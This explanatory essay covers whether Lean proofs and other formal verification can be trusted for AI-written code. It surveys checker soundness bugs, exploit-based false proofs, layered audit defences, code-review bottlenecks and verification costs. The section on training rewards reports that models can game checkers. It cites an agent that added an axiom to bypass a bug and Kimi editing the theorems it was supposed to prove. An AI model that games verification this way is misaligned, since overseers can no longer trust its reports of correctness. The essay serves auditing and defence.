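Paulson, one of Isabelle's creators, argues in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that Lean's checker does too much. He points out that systems such as HOL Light construct data types and recursive functions from a few axioms, outside the checker. This is tedious for their developers, but a mistake in the construction cannot produce a false theorem. Lean and Rocq build these features into the checker, where both have had soundness bugs.

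Paulson also doubts the value of storing proofs for a second checker to examine. At the end of July he knew of no case where one had caught an error that the main checker had missed. Within days there was better evidence for using one. Selsam had used a cybersecurity AI to look for more mistakes in Lean's checker, and nanoda caught everything that search found. It then rejected the exploits of the equality bug. However, the second August fault let the same false proof past both checkers, so a second checker clearly helps but does not guarantee that a proof is correct.

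### Faults in the surrounding language

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a false proof that involved no bug in the checker. In September 2026 the security company reported that two versions of a Lean function for cutting up text disagreed:

```
piece = extract one byte of text, starting at an enormous position

logical definition:  piece is empty
compiled program:    piece is the whole text
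```

Lean normally evaluates functions by their logical definitions. To save time, an author can instead have Lean run the compiled program and accept its answer. Trail of Bits used both methods on the same piece of text, proved that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and derived Fermat's Last Theorem from the contradiction.

The checker worked correctly in this case. Accepting the compiled program's answer adds an axiom to the proof, and Lean lists that axiom when someone asks what the theorem depends on. The buffer overflow reported on kirancodes.me in April was also in Lean's runtime, not its checker. But the official checker runs on that runtime, so the overflowing counter could corrupt the checker's memory on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes free.

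A fault in the front end can also mislead an auditor. After one affected DeepSeek's work on AI proofs, Rute (2025) pointed out that if Lean drops a theorem, the checker finds no errors because there is nothing left to check. An auditor therefore needs to confirm that the theorem is still there.

### What each defence catches

The official advice in Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* separates honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which set out to deceive. It puts AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed in the malicious group. The checks get stricter from top to bottom:

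| Check | Catches | Can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Lean shows no errors | An unfinished proof of this theorem | Gaps in other theorems that it uses |
| List the axioms | Gaps anywhere, added assumptions, answers taken from compiled code | Bugs in the checker, theorems added without a check |
| Recheck the stored proofs | Theorems that a metaprogram added without a check | Corrupted files, tricks that change what the statement means |
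| Export the proof and check it in a separate process | Metaprograms that tamper with the checker, altered statements | Checker bugs that the exported proof can still trigger |
| Use several independent checkers | Bugs that at least one checker doesn't have | A proof that exploits a bug in every checker |
| Read the statement and definitions | A theorem about the wrong thing | Human mistakes |

Listing a proof's axioms quickly exposes the most common shortcut, which is to fill a gap with the word `sorry`. Lean records `sorry` as an axiom, and a finished proof should list at most Lean's three standard axioms. But the Collatz bug didn't need an axiom. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, used it to prove 0 = 1, and Lean reported that the theorem depended on no axioms. Rechecking the stored proof with Lean's own tool did not expose the error either.

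A tool called comparator performs the separate check. The auditor writes the theorem's statement in a trusted file. Comparator builds the untrusted proof in a sandbox, exports it as plain data, and has one or more checkers examine it outside the sandbox. It also confirms that the proof establishes the auditor's statement, and this step deals with Rute's missing theorem. Comparator was enough to stop the 22 July bug, but the Collatz bug could get past it because the bad definition was part of the exported data.

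Since October, Lean has shipped with four additional checkers and a command that runs them all (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Under close supervision by Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO, Claude wrote one of the checkers, con-leche, in Lean and proved it consistent. The theorem states that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning a collection of sets that makes it true. No model can make False true, so con-leche's algorithm can't accept a proof of False.

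The official checker verified this proof, so if Claude had exploited a bug in that checker, the new one could be unsound too. Running the proof through other checkers reduces this risk. The proof also assumes that set theory is consistent. Con-leche depends on Lean's compiler and runtime, so Breitner had AI translate it into Rust and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. A false proof would now probably have to exploit a bug in Lean's compiler or runtime and another in Rust's.

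Rute suggested translating a proof into a different logic, which is a more thorough form of independence. Kaashoek and Zeldovich did something close to this when they had an agent move the xv6 proof from Rocq to Lean. A trick that relied on a bug in Rocq's checker would probably fail in Lean.

### Four questions about AI-generated Lean code

In November 2026, *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, a post on the mathematics blog Xena Project, proposed four questions to answer before relying on an AI-generated proof. Does the Lean statement match the claim? Does the code compile? Does the proof use only accepted axioms? Does a second checker agree?

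The blog's example of a mismatch is a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample and nobody could prove this version. Other misstatements make a theorem too easy to prove. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) gives a deliberate misstatement of the Goldbach conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The misstated version used a subtraction that stops at zero, so 3 + 3 counted as a way to make 20, and six checkers accepted the proof.

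OpenAI released Lean code for 290 theorems in October 2026. In about 38 cases, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

Reading a statement is much less work than reading a proof, but it can still take a long time. The company Axiom's statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem in algebra, relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The blog's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully, and considered the proof the best evidence that they are right. This makes sense for a classification, because a wrong definition would probably make the theorem false. A proof is much weaker evidence that a software specification is right, because leaving out a requirement makes the proof easier.

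Compiling the code can also be a serious obstacle. The blog's author ran out of memory trying to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and succeeded only on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Untrusted code also has to run in a sandbox, because a metaprogram can delete files.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applied the four questions to the 26 Lean files behind claims on its own website. Six checkers accepted all 26. Under the newest version of Lean, two files no longer compiled, and the axiom lists for eight theorems included a standard axiom that hadn't been there before, because Lean's library had changed. An auditor should therefore record the version of Lean along with the result. Thirteen statements on the website also claimed more than the files proved, which no checker could have detected.

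### When training rewards acceptance

The 2026 bugs hardly matter for an honest author, because nobody triggers them by accident. But AI companies can train models on Lean by rewarding every proof that the checker accepts, and this rewards an exploit as much as a valid proof. A single exploit works for every theorem, including false ones, so it would help the model most on problems it can't solve with a valid proof.

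Max and Thomas, who made the bet, both expect models to do this but disagree about whether anyone would notice. Max has bet $256 that within a year a flawed AI-generated proof of a significant result will pass comparator, and that experienced Lean users will take at least 48 hours to find the flaw. He notes that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its models found soundness bugs in a deliberate search or while cheating in training.

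Thomas, who writes Lean metaprograms professionally, expects reviewers to find such a flaw sooner because exploits are brittle. For example, if somebody writes the bad definition from the Collatz proof as ordinary source code, Lean immediately reports an error. Reviewers can examine the exported data in many ways like this without running the attacker's code. He worries more about a small exploit hidden in an enormous proof, since models can produce 100 million lines.

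The public record contains milder cheating than this. The agent on the xv6 project added an axiom to get past a bug, which listing the axioms exposes. Kimi edited theorems it was supposed to prove, which comparing the statements with a trusted copy exposes. None of the false proofs in the table above is known to have come from a model that was trying to pass off bad work as good, but they show that models can find the necessary bugs when people ask them to. Brossard reports that de Moura wrote in July, "This is going to keep happening."

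"Checked in Lean" is therefore weak evidence if it means only that an untrusted agent's project compiled without errors. It is strong evidence if the auditor wrote or read the statement, the axiom list is clean, and several up-to-date checkers accepted the exported proof in a separate process. Even then, the auditor should consider what else supports the claim. Only the checkers supported the Collatz "disproof", and extensive computer searches contradicted it. A proof that a parser never crashes can have independent support, because a fuzzer can run the parser millions of times and may find a crash even if the proof exploits a bug in the checker.

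Stored proofs also make it possible to recover from a checker bug. Brossard warns that security certifications based on Lean proofs would be in doubt until somebody rechecked the proofs with a repaired version. Rechecking takes computer time but no new human review, and it exposes any proof that depended on the bug. con-leche checks the 2.5 million lines of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, in about 100 seconds, but de Moura reports that the current way of running external checkers does not scale to developments of tens of millions of lines.

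## How much AI-written code these methods can cover

Even with a trustworthy checker, a proof covers only the code and the property that somebody chose. The cases so far range from bug fixes of a few lines to the tens of millions of lines that Infer checked at Facebook:

| Case | Property | Who supplies the hints | Amount of code | Effort | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminator | Driver routines return | The tool | Up to 35,000 lines per driver | 5 seconds to 44 hours of computing | Sort bugs from false alarms |
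| eBPF verifier | Memory safety, termination | The tool | Small kernel extensions | Up to a million simulated instructions | Rewrite rejected programs |
| Astrée | No run-time errors | The tool, after experts tune it | 132,000 lines (Airbus A340) | 80 minutes of computing | Remove every false alarm |
| Infer | Common faults, no guarantee | The tool | Tens of millions of lines | Depends mostly on the size of each edit | Decide what to fix |
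| SLAM | Rules for calling Windows | The tool | Single drivers | Finished on 97–100% of checks | Write the rules and a model of Windows |
| BMC-Agent with CBMC | Mostly memory and arithmetic errors, up to a loop limit | A language model | 15,000 lines (VibeOS) | About 15 cents a function | Inspect contracts, limits and reports |
| seL4 | C code follows its specification | People | 8,700 lines | About 20 person-years | Everything except checking the proof |
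| xv6 | Limits on console output | AI agents, with researchers' guidance | 6,657 lines | Two researchers, 102 days | Choose abstractions, read 4,627 lines of definitions |
| lean-zip | Decompression reverses compression | An AI agent | One library | Not published | Set the goal, read the theorem |
| 123 libraries | A fuzz test never crashes | AI agents | 239 entry points | 180 million lines of proof | Judge the harnesses and machine models |
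| SWE-Proof | A repaired function meets its specification | AI agents | 500 fixes, mostly a few lines long | Not published | Judge whether the specification covers the issue |

The guarantee gets weaker as the code gets larger, from the detailed theorems about two small kernels to Infer, which guarantees nothing. The 123 libraries contain far more code in total, but each proof covers a single fuzz test. AI models now do much of the work of supplying hints, but a person still has to decide or inspect something in every case.

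### How much code models write, and who reads it

Nobody has measured what share of all new code AI writes, as EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) points out. Google put its own share at 75% in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn, with engineers approving the code. In a survey by the company Sonar, 1,149 professionals estimated that AI had written or significantly helped with an average of 42% of their code in 2025.

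GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, counts pull requests instead. Agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026). GitHub counts only the agents it can detect, so the true share is probably higher. Projects on the site merged 1.3 billion pull requests in the year to September, about three times as many as two years earlier.

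He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026 they had roughly done so, and AI had written about 90% of the pull requests. The total number had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers only to 1.5 times, so each reviewer handled twice as many:

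| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| A review by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

Together, these figures mean that the number of changes without a written comment from a human reviewer roughly quadrupled. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is somewhat reassuring, but that share doesn't account for defects nobody has noticed yet.

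Review has become a bottleneck elsewhere too. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) found in data from 718 firms that coding agents raised productivity more than they raised the output of finished software. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent more changes back for revision. So reviewers at these firms seem to have given each change more attention, while those at the company that He and colleagues studied gave each change less.

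*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at open-source projects from 224 organisations that develop AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the review rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower. The gap disappears when contributors are weighted, so a few very active contributors may account for it. For "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

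An auditor who proposes formal checks is therefore often competing with an approval that took a few seconds.

### A firm that merges 100,000 lines a day

A firm that merged 100,000 lines every working day would need roughly 800 developers working at the pace of those in He and colleagues' study. At the company they studied, the average active developer opened 44 pull requests in April 2026, and the median pull request changed 61 lines. That makes about 2,700 lines per developer that month. The firm would need fewer developers if some changes were very large.

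The firm runs static analysis on everything, bounded model checking on a tenth of the code and full proof on a hundredth. The calculation rests on these assumptions, several of them taken from earlier cases:

- An engineer costs $100 an hour and carefully reads 100 lines of code or specification in that time, so reading costs $1 a line.
- Static analysis gives one warning per 1,000 lines that needs a decision. A filter like Evident costs 50 cents per warning and removes half of them. A person spends 15 minutes on each of the rest.
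- A function has 25 lines, the average in VibeOS. Bounded checking costs 15 cents a function, and 7% of functions produce a report that takes 15 minutes to judge. Somebody also reads a three-line contract for each function.
- A full proof costs 40 cents per line of code. The Claude subscriptions for xv6 came to about 45 cents a line.
- A full specification has half a line per line of code. The figure for seL4 was about the same, and for xv6 it was 0.7.

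| Method | Lines covered | Machine cost per day | Human time per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | 100,000 | $50 | 12.5 hours |
| Bounded checking | 10,000 | $60 | 19 hours |
| Full proof | 1,000 | $400 | 5 hours |
| Total | – | $510 | 36.5 hours |

Astrée's 80-minute run suggests that the static analyser's computing costs too little to matter. The human time costs $3,650, or 88% of the total, and five engineers could do the work. Reading all the code at the same speed would take 1,000 person-hours a day.

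Full proof used to take too much labor to be practical. Kleppmann (2025) calculates in *Prediction* that proving seL4 took half a person-day per line of code. At that rate, proving 1,000 lines a day would take 500 people.

The 40-cent figure is the least certain assumption. It leaves out the computers that the xv6 researchers rented, and the price of a subscription may not reflect what the computing costs. The next table therefore varies the price of a proof by a factor of 100 and the length of the specification by a factor of 20. Each entry is the daily cost of fully proving 1,000 lines, with the share that goes on reading specifications:

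| Specification per line of code | Proof at 4 cents a line | Proof at 40 cents a line | Proof at $4 a line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 lines | $140 (71%) | $500 (20%) | $4,100 (2%) |
| 0.5 lines | $540 (93%) | $900 (56%) | $4,500 (11%) |
| 2 lines | $2,040 (98%) | $2,400 (83%) | $6,000 (33%) |

If a proof costs q dollars per line of code, and each line of code needs s lines of specification, the total cost is 1,000 × (q + s) dollars. Reading the specifications costs more than proving the code when s is greater than q. With half a line of specification per line of code, reading costs more once proofs cost less than 50 cents a line, so the xv6 figures put the firm close to the point where the two costs are equal.

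Proving all 100,000 lines would cost $40,000 a day for the machines and $50,000 for 500 hours of reading. If proofs became ten times cheaper, the machine cost would fall to $4,000 a day, but the reading cost would stay the same. Writing the code may cost less than either. According to *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, AI agents wrote a 100,000-line C compiler for under $20,000.

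The reading estimate assumes that every specification is good on the first attempt. In the SWE-Proof study, only 56% of the specifications that an agent wrote from an issue passed an audit. If the firm's engineers also accepted only 56% of specifications and had to read each new version in full, they would read 1.8 versions of each specification on average, and the five hours for full proof would become nine.

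### Ways to cover more code

A universal property such as memory safety is attractive because one specification serves every program, so s in the formula is close to zero. Proving it for all of the firm's code would cost about $40,000 a day at 40 cents a line, or $4,000 at 4 cents, and would require almost no reading. For such a property, cheaper proofs lead directly to more coverage. Logic bugs would remain, but the benefit could be large because memory errors account for about 70% of security vulnerabilities, according to *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, an essay on the practical barriers to verification.

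Sharing a library also spreads the cost of reading its specification across the firms that use it. If 10,000 firms use a compression library with a 5,000-line specification, one careful reading costs $5,000, or 50 cents per firm. De Moura wants to rebuild the most widely used software as shared components of this kind, starting with those for encryption, data storage and compilers. He also expects proofs to help where components meet. If a storage library guarantees exactly what a payment program assumes about it, nobody has to test that assumption again.

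The essay on barriers suggests that verified code can be hard to adopt. Researchers spent ten years on miTLS, a verified library for secure internet connections, but few programs use it. Its functions differ from those of the popular OpenSSL, so programmers would have to rewrite applications that use OpenSSL in order to switch. Firefox did adopt code from the verified encryption library HACL*, although the generated code did not match Firefox's style rules at first. An AI agent could probably do much of this adaptation, but the maintainers would still have to accept the result.

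Most code that a firm merges changes existing code. In a study by He and colleagues, the code base grew by about 2.5 million lines while developers opened 196,212 pull requests. That is about 13 lines per request, but a typical request changed several times as many. A firm that had to redo each proof from scratch after every edit would waste most of its effort.

In 1979, Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis predicted that this would make program verification impractical, because verifying a modified program might be as hard as verifying the original. Donaldson (2026) thinks that AI greatly weakens their argument. Language models are good at repairing proofs, as the xv6 updates showed. They could also repair Dafny proofs at Amazon, which sometimes fail after small, seemingly unrelated edits. An agent can keep adjusting the solver's settings and the hints until the proof works again.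 Infer reduces the work of rechecking modified code by reusing its summaries of unchanged functions.

Agents can also write code with the proof in mind, as Claude did for lean-zip, where a simple program served as the specification of a faster one. De Moura recommends this as a general way to shorten specifications. Take a shop that wants the total of all orders for one customer:

```
total(customer):
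    sum = 0
    for each order in the shop:
        if order.customer == customer: sum = sum + order.price
    return sum
```

An engineer can check these five lines in a few minutes. The real program might take 2,000 lines because it keeps running totals, spreads the orders over several machines and saves results for later. If an agent proves that both programs always return the same number, nobody has to read the 2,000 lines to trust the total. Here s is 5/2,000, or 0.0025. The method works well when the result is simple to describe but hard to compute quickly, which is true of databases and compression but not of a tax form with hundreds of exceptions.

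### Software that resists proof

Some parts of a user interface can be specified exactly. For example, an agent could prove that pressing "cancel" never sends an order. But no formula defines whether customers will understand the button, so designers find out by watching them use it. Large programs that people use in many ways, such as web browsers, can also be specified only in part, because their developers can't list in advance every behaviour they want.

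If only the code changes, as when a programmer makes a function faster, the old theorem still states what the firm wants, and an agent only has to repair the proof. But if the requirements change, as when the firm decides that refunds now need a manager's approval, the theorem has to change too, and somebody has to read the new one. At the company He and colleagues studied, new features per developer grew by a factor of 2.1, faster than pull requests overall. So AI may increase the number of new specifications as well as the amount of code.

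Distributed systems, which run on several computers that exchange messages, are especially prone to state explosion. Two processes with ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and three can interleave in about 5.5 trillion. Donaldson doubts that AI can help tools that search states automatically much with this problem, because "a clever language model cannot make the state space of a system smaller!"

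A proof that uses an invariant doesn't need to list every order in which events can happen. Researchers used Veil, a tool built on Lean, to prove that computers running a protocol called Rabia never settle on different values, however many take part. They also found an inconsistency in an earlier verification of Rabia that two other tools had missed. According to de Moura, Claude Code can work out most of the necessary invariants for simpler protocols within minutes. The essay on barriers is more doubtful about concurrent systems and cites the lack of a proof for the multi-core version of seL4. However, xv6 now has a proof that covers eight cores. The remaining difficulty is describing the real network, including how computers and connections can fail.

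Some programs contain neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training rather than rules written by a programmer. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's 2026 plan for a programme run by the UK research agency ARIA, proposes certificates for these too. One kind is a Lyapunov function, which is like a ranking function, but for physical systems. It assigns a number V(x) to each state x. V is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step.

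Suppose a neural network controls a heater, e is the difference between the actual and the desired temperature, and V(e) = |e|. If a checker confirms that the next difference e′ always satisfies |e′| ≤ 0.9 × |e|, then after 22 steps the error is less than a tenth of its initial size. This check doesn't require an explanation of why the network produces particular settings. For complicated systems, a second neural network can learn a suitable V, and a failed check supplies a counterexample for further training.

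The guarantee depends on a model of the building, which won't include a window that somebody leaves open. It also requires a target that can be written as a formula, such as "the room is at 20 degrees" but not "the camera image shows a pedestrian." Donaldson's own project, Keystone, aims to verify the software that runs language models. This software has such a target because the next word fragment a model produces is an exact mathematical function of its weights and the preceding text. A proof could show that the software computes this function correctly and keeps customers' data separate, but not that the model's answer is true.

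### Where the optimists and the sceptics differ

Kleppmann argues that a firm will pay for a proof only if it costs less than the bugs it prevents, and that for most software it has cost far more. He predicted in December 2025 that AI would reverse this and bring formal verification into ordinary software development, so that programmers would no longer look at AI-written code, just as they don't look at the machine code from a compiler. He expects culture to become the main obstacle, while de Moura expects it to be the quality of the tools, since general-purpose models can already write the proofs.

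In line with this view, ARIA's programme moved £18 million from training specialised models into tools for proof and modelling, because general models had improved faster than expected. Ammann hopes a small team will be able to direct and audit a much larger group of agents.

None of them expects people to disappear from the process. Kleppmann writes that the difficulty will move to defining the specification, and Ammann writes that trust will concentrate in "the specs and surrounding assumptions". Sceptics largely agree. Ma and colleagues conclude that faithfully translating informal intent into a specification is the open problem. Both sides also accept that a proof can be wrong about the world if its model of the machine is wrong. They disagree about how fast the remaining work grows as the code grows.

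For the proofs, the essay on barriers argues that effort grows with the square of the code's size. Taking 20 person-years for 10,000 lines from seL4, it estimates the effort for n lines as

P(n) = 20 × (n / 10,000)² person-years.

It then estimates how much code a project could prove correct with 7,500 person-years, a 2008 estimate of the effort behind the whole Linux kernel. The formula gives about 190,000 lines without AI, 610,000 if AI makes the work ten times faster, and 1.9 million if it makes it a hundred times faster. The essay rounds all three down. For comparison, Linux has about 40 million lines. Because the effort grows with the square of the code's size, a hundredfold speed-up allows only ten times as much code.

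The essay gave a speed-up of 3 to 10 times as the most plausible over the next few years. Its formula gives about nine person-years for a kernel the size of xv6, and the researchers needed at most seven person-months, about one-fifteenth of that. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that the essay's speed-up estimate was too low.

The evidence that proof effort grows with the square of code size is thin and comes mostly from seL4, where many invariants involve the whole kernel. Suppose a 100,000-line system consists of ten equal parts that interact only through small, fixed interfaces. Proving each part separately by hand would take 10 × 20 = 200 person-years, compared with 2,000 for the system as a whole. An agent that can redesign the code might create such interfaces. But members of the seL4 project, whom Donaldson quotes, found that interfaces between parts of a proof are rarely small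 or stable.

Researchers could measure how the cost of proof grows with code size by having the same agents prove the same kind of property for systems of 10,000, 100,000 and a million lines. If ten times as much code costs about ten times as much to prove, building de Moura's verified software stack is mainly a matter of money. If it costs a hundred times as much, even very cheap agents will only be able to verify systems much smaller than an operating system like Linux. Galois' *Formal Verification Benchmarks Are the Key to Ironclad Software Infrastructure* argues for tests on real code that keeps changing, with tasks that models cannot have seen in training, so the experiment should also put each system through a year of ordinary edits.

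The human attention needed to review specifications has to be measured separately, and none of these projects has published such a measurement. Researchers could plant omissions in specifications, have engineers review them with the best AI assistance available, and record how long the engineers take and how many omissions they find. A fall in reading time per 1,000 lines of code would support Kleppmann and Ammann only if the engineers still found the omissions. If reading time stayed at five hours per 1,000 lines, the firm in the example would need more than 60 people reading specifications full-time to prove everything it merges, even if the proofs were free.
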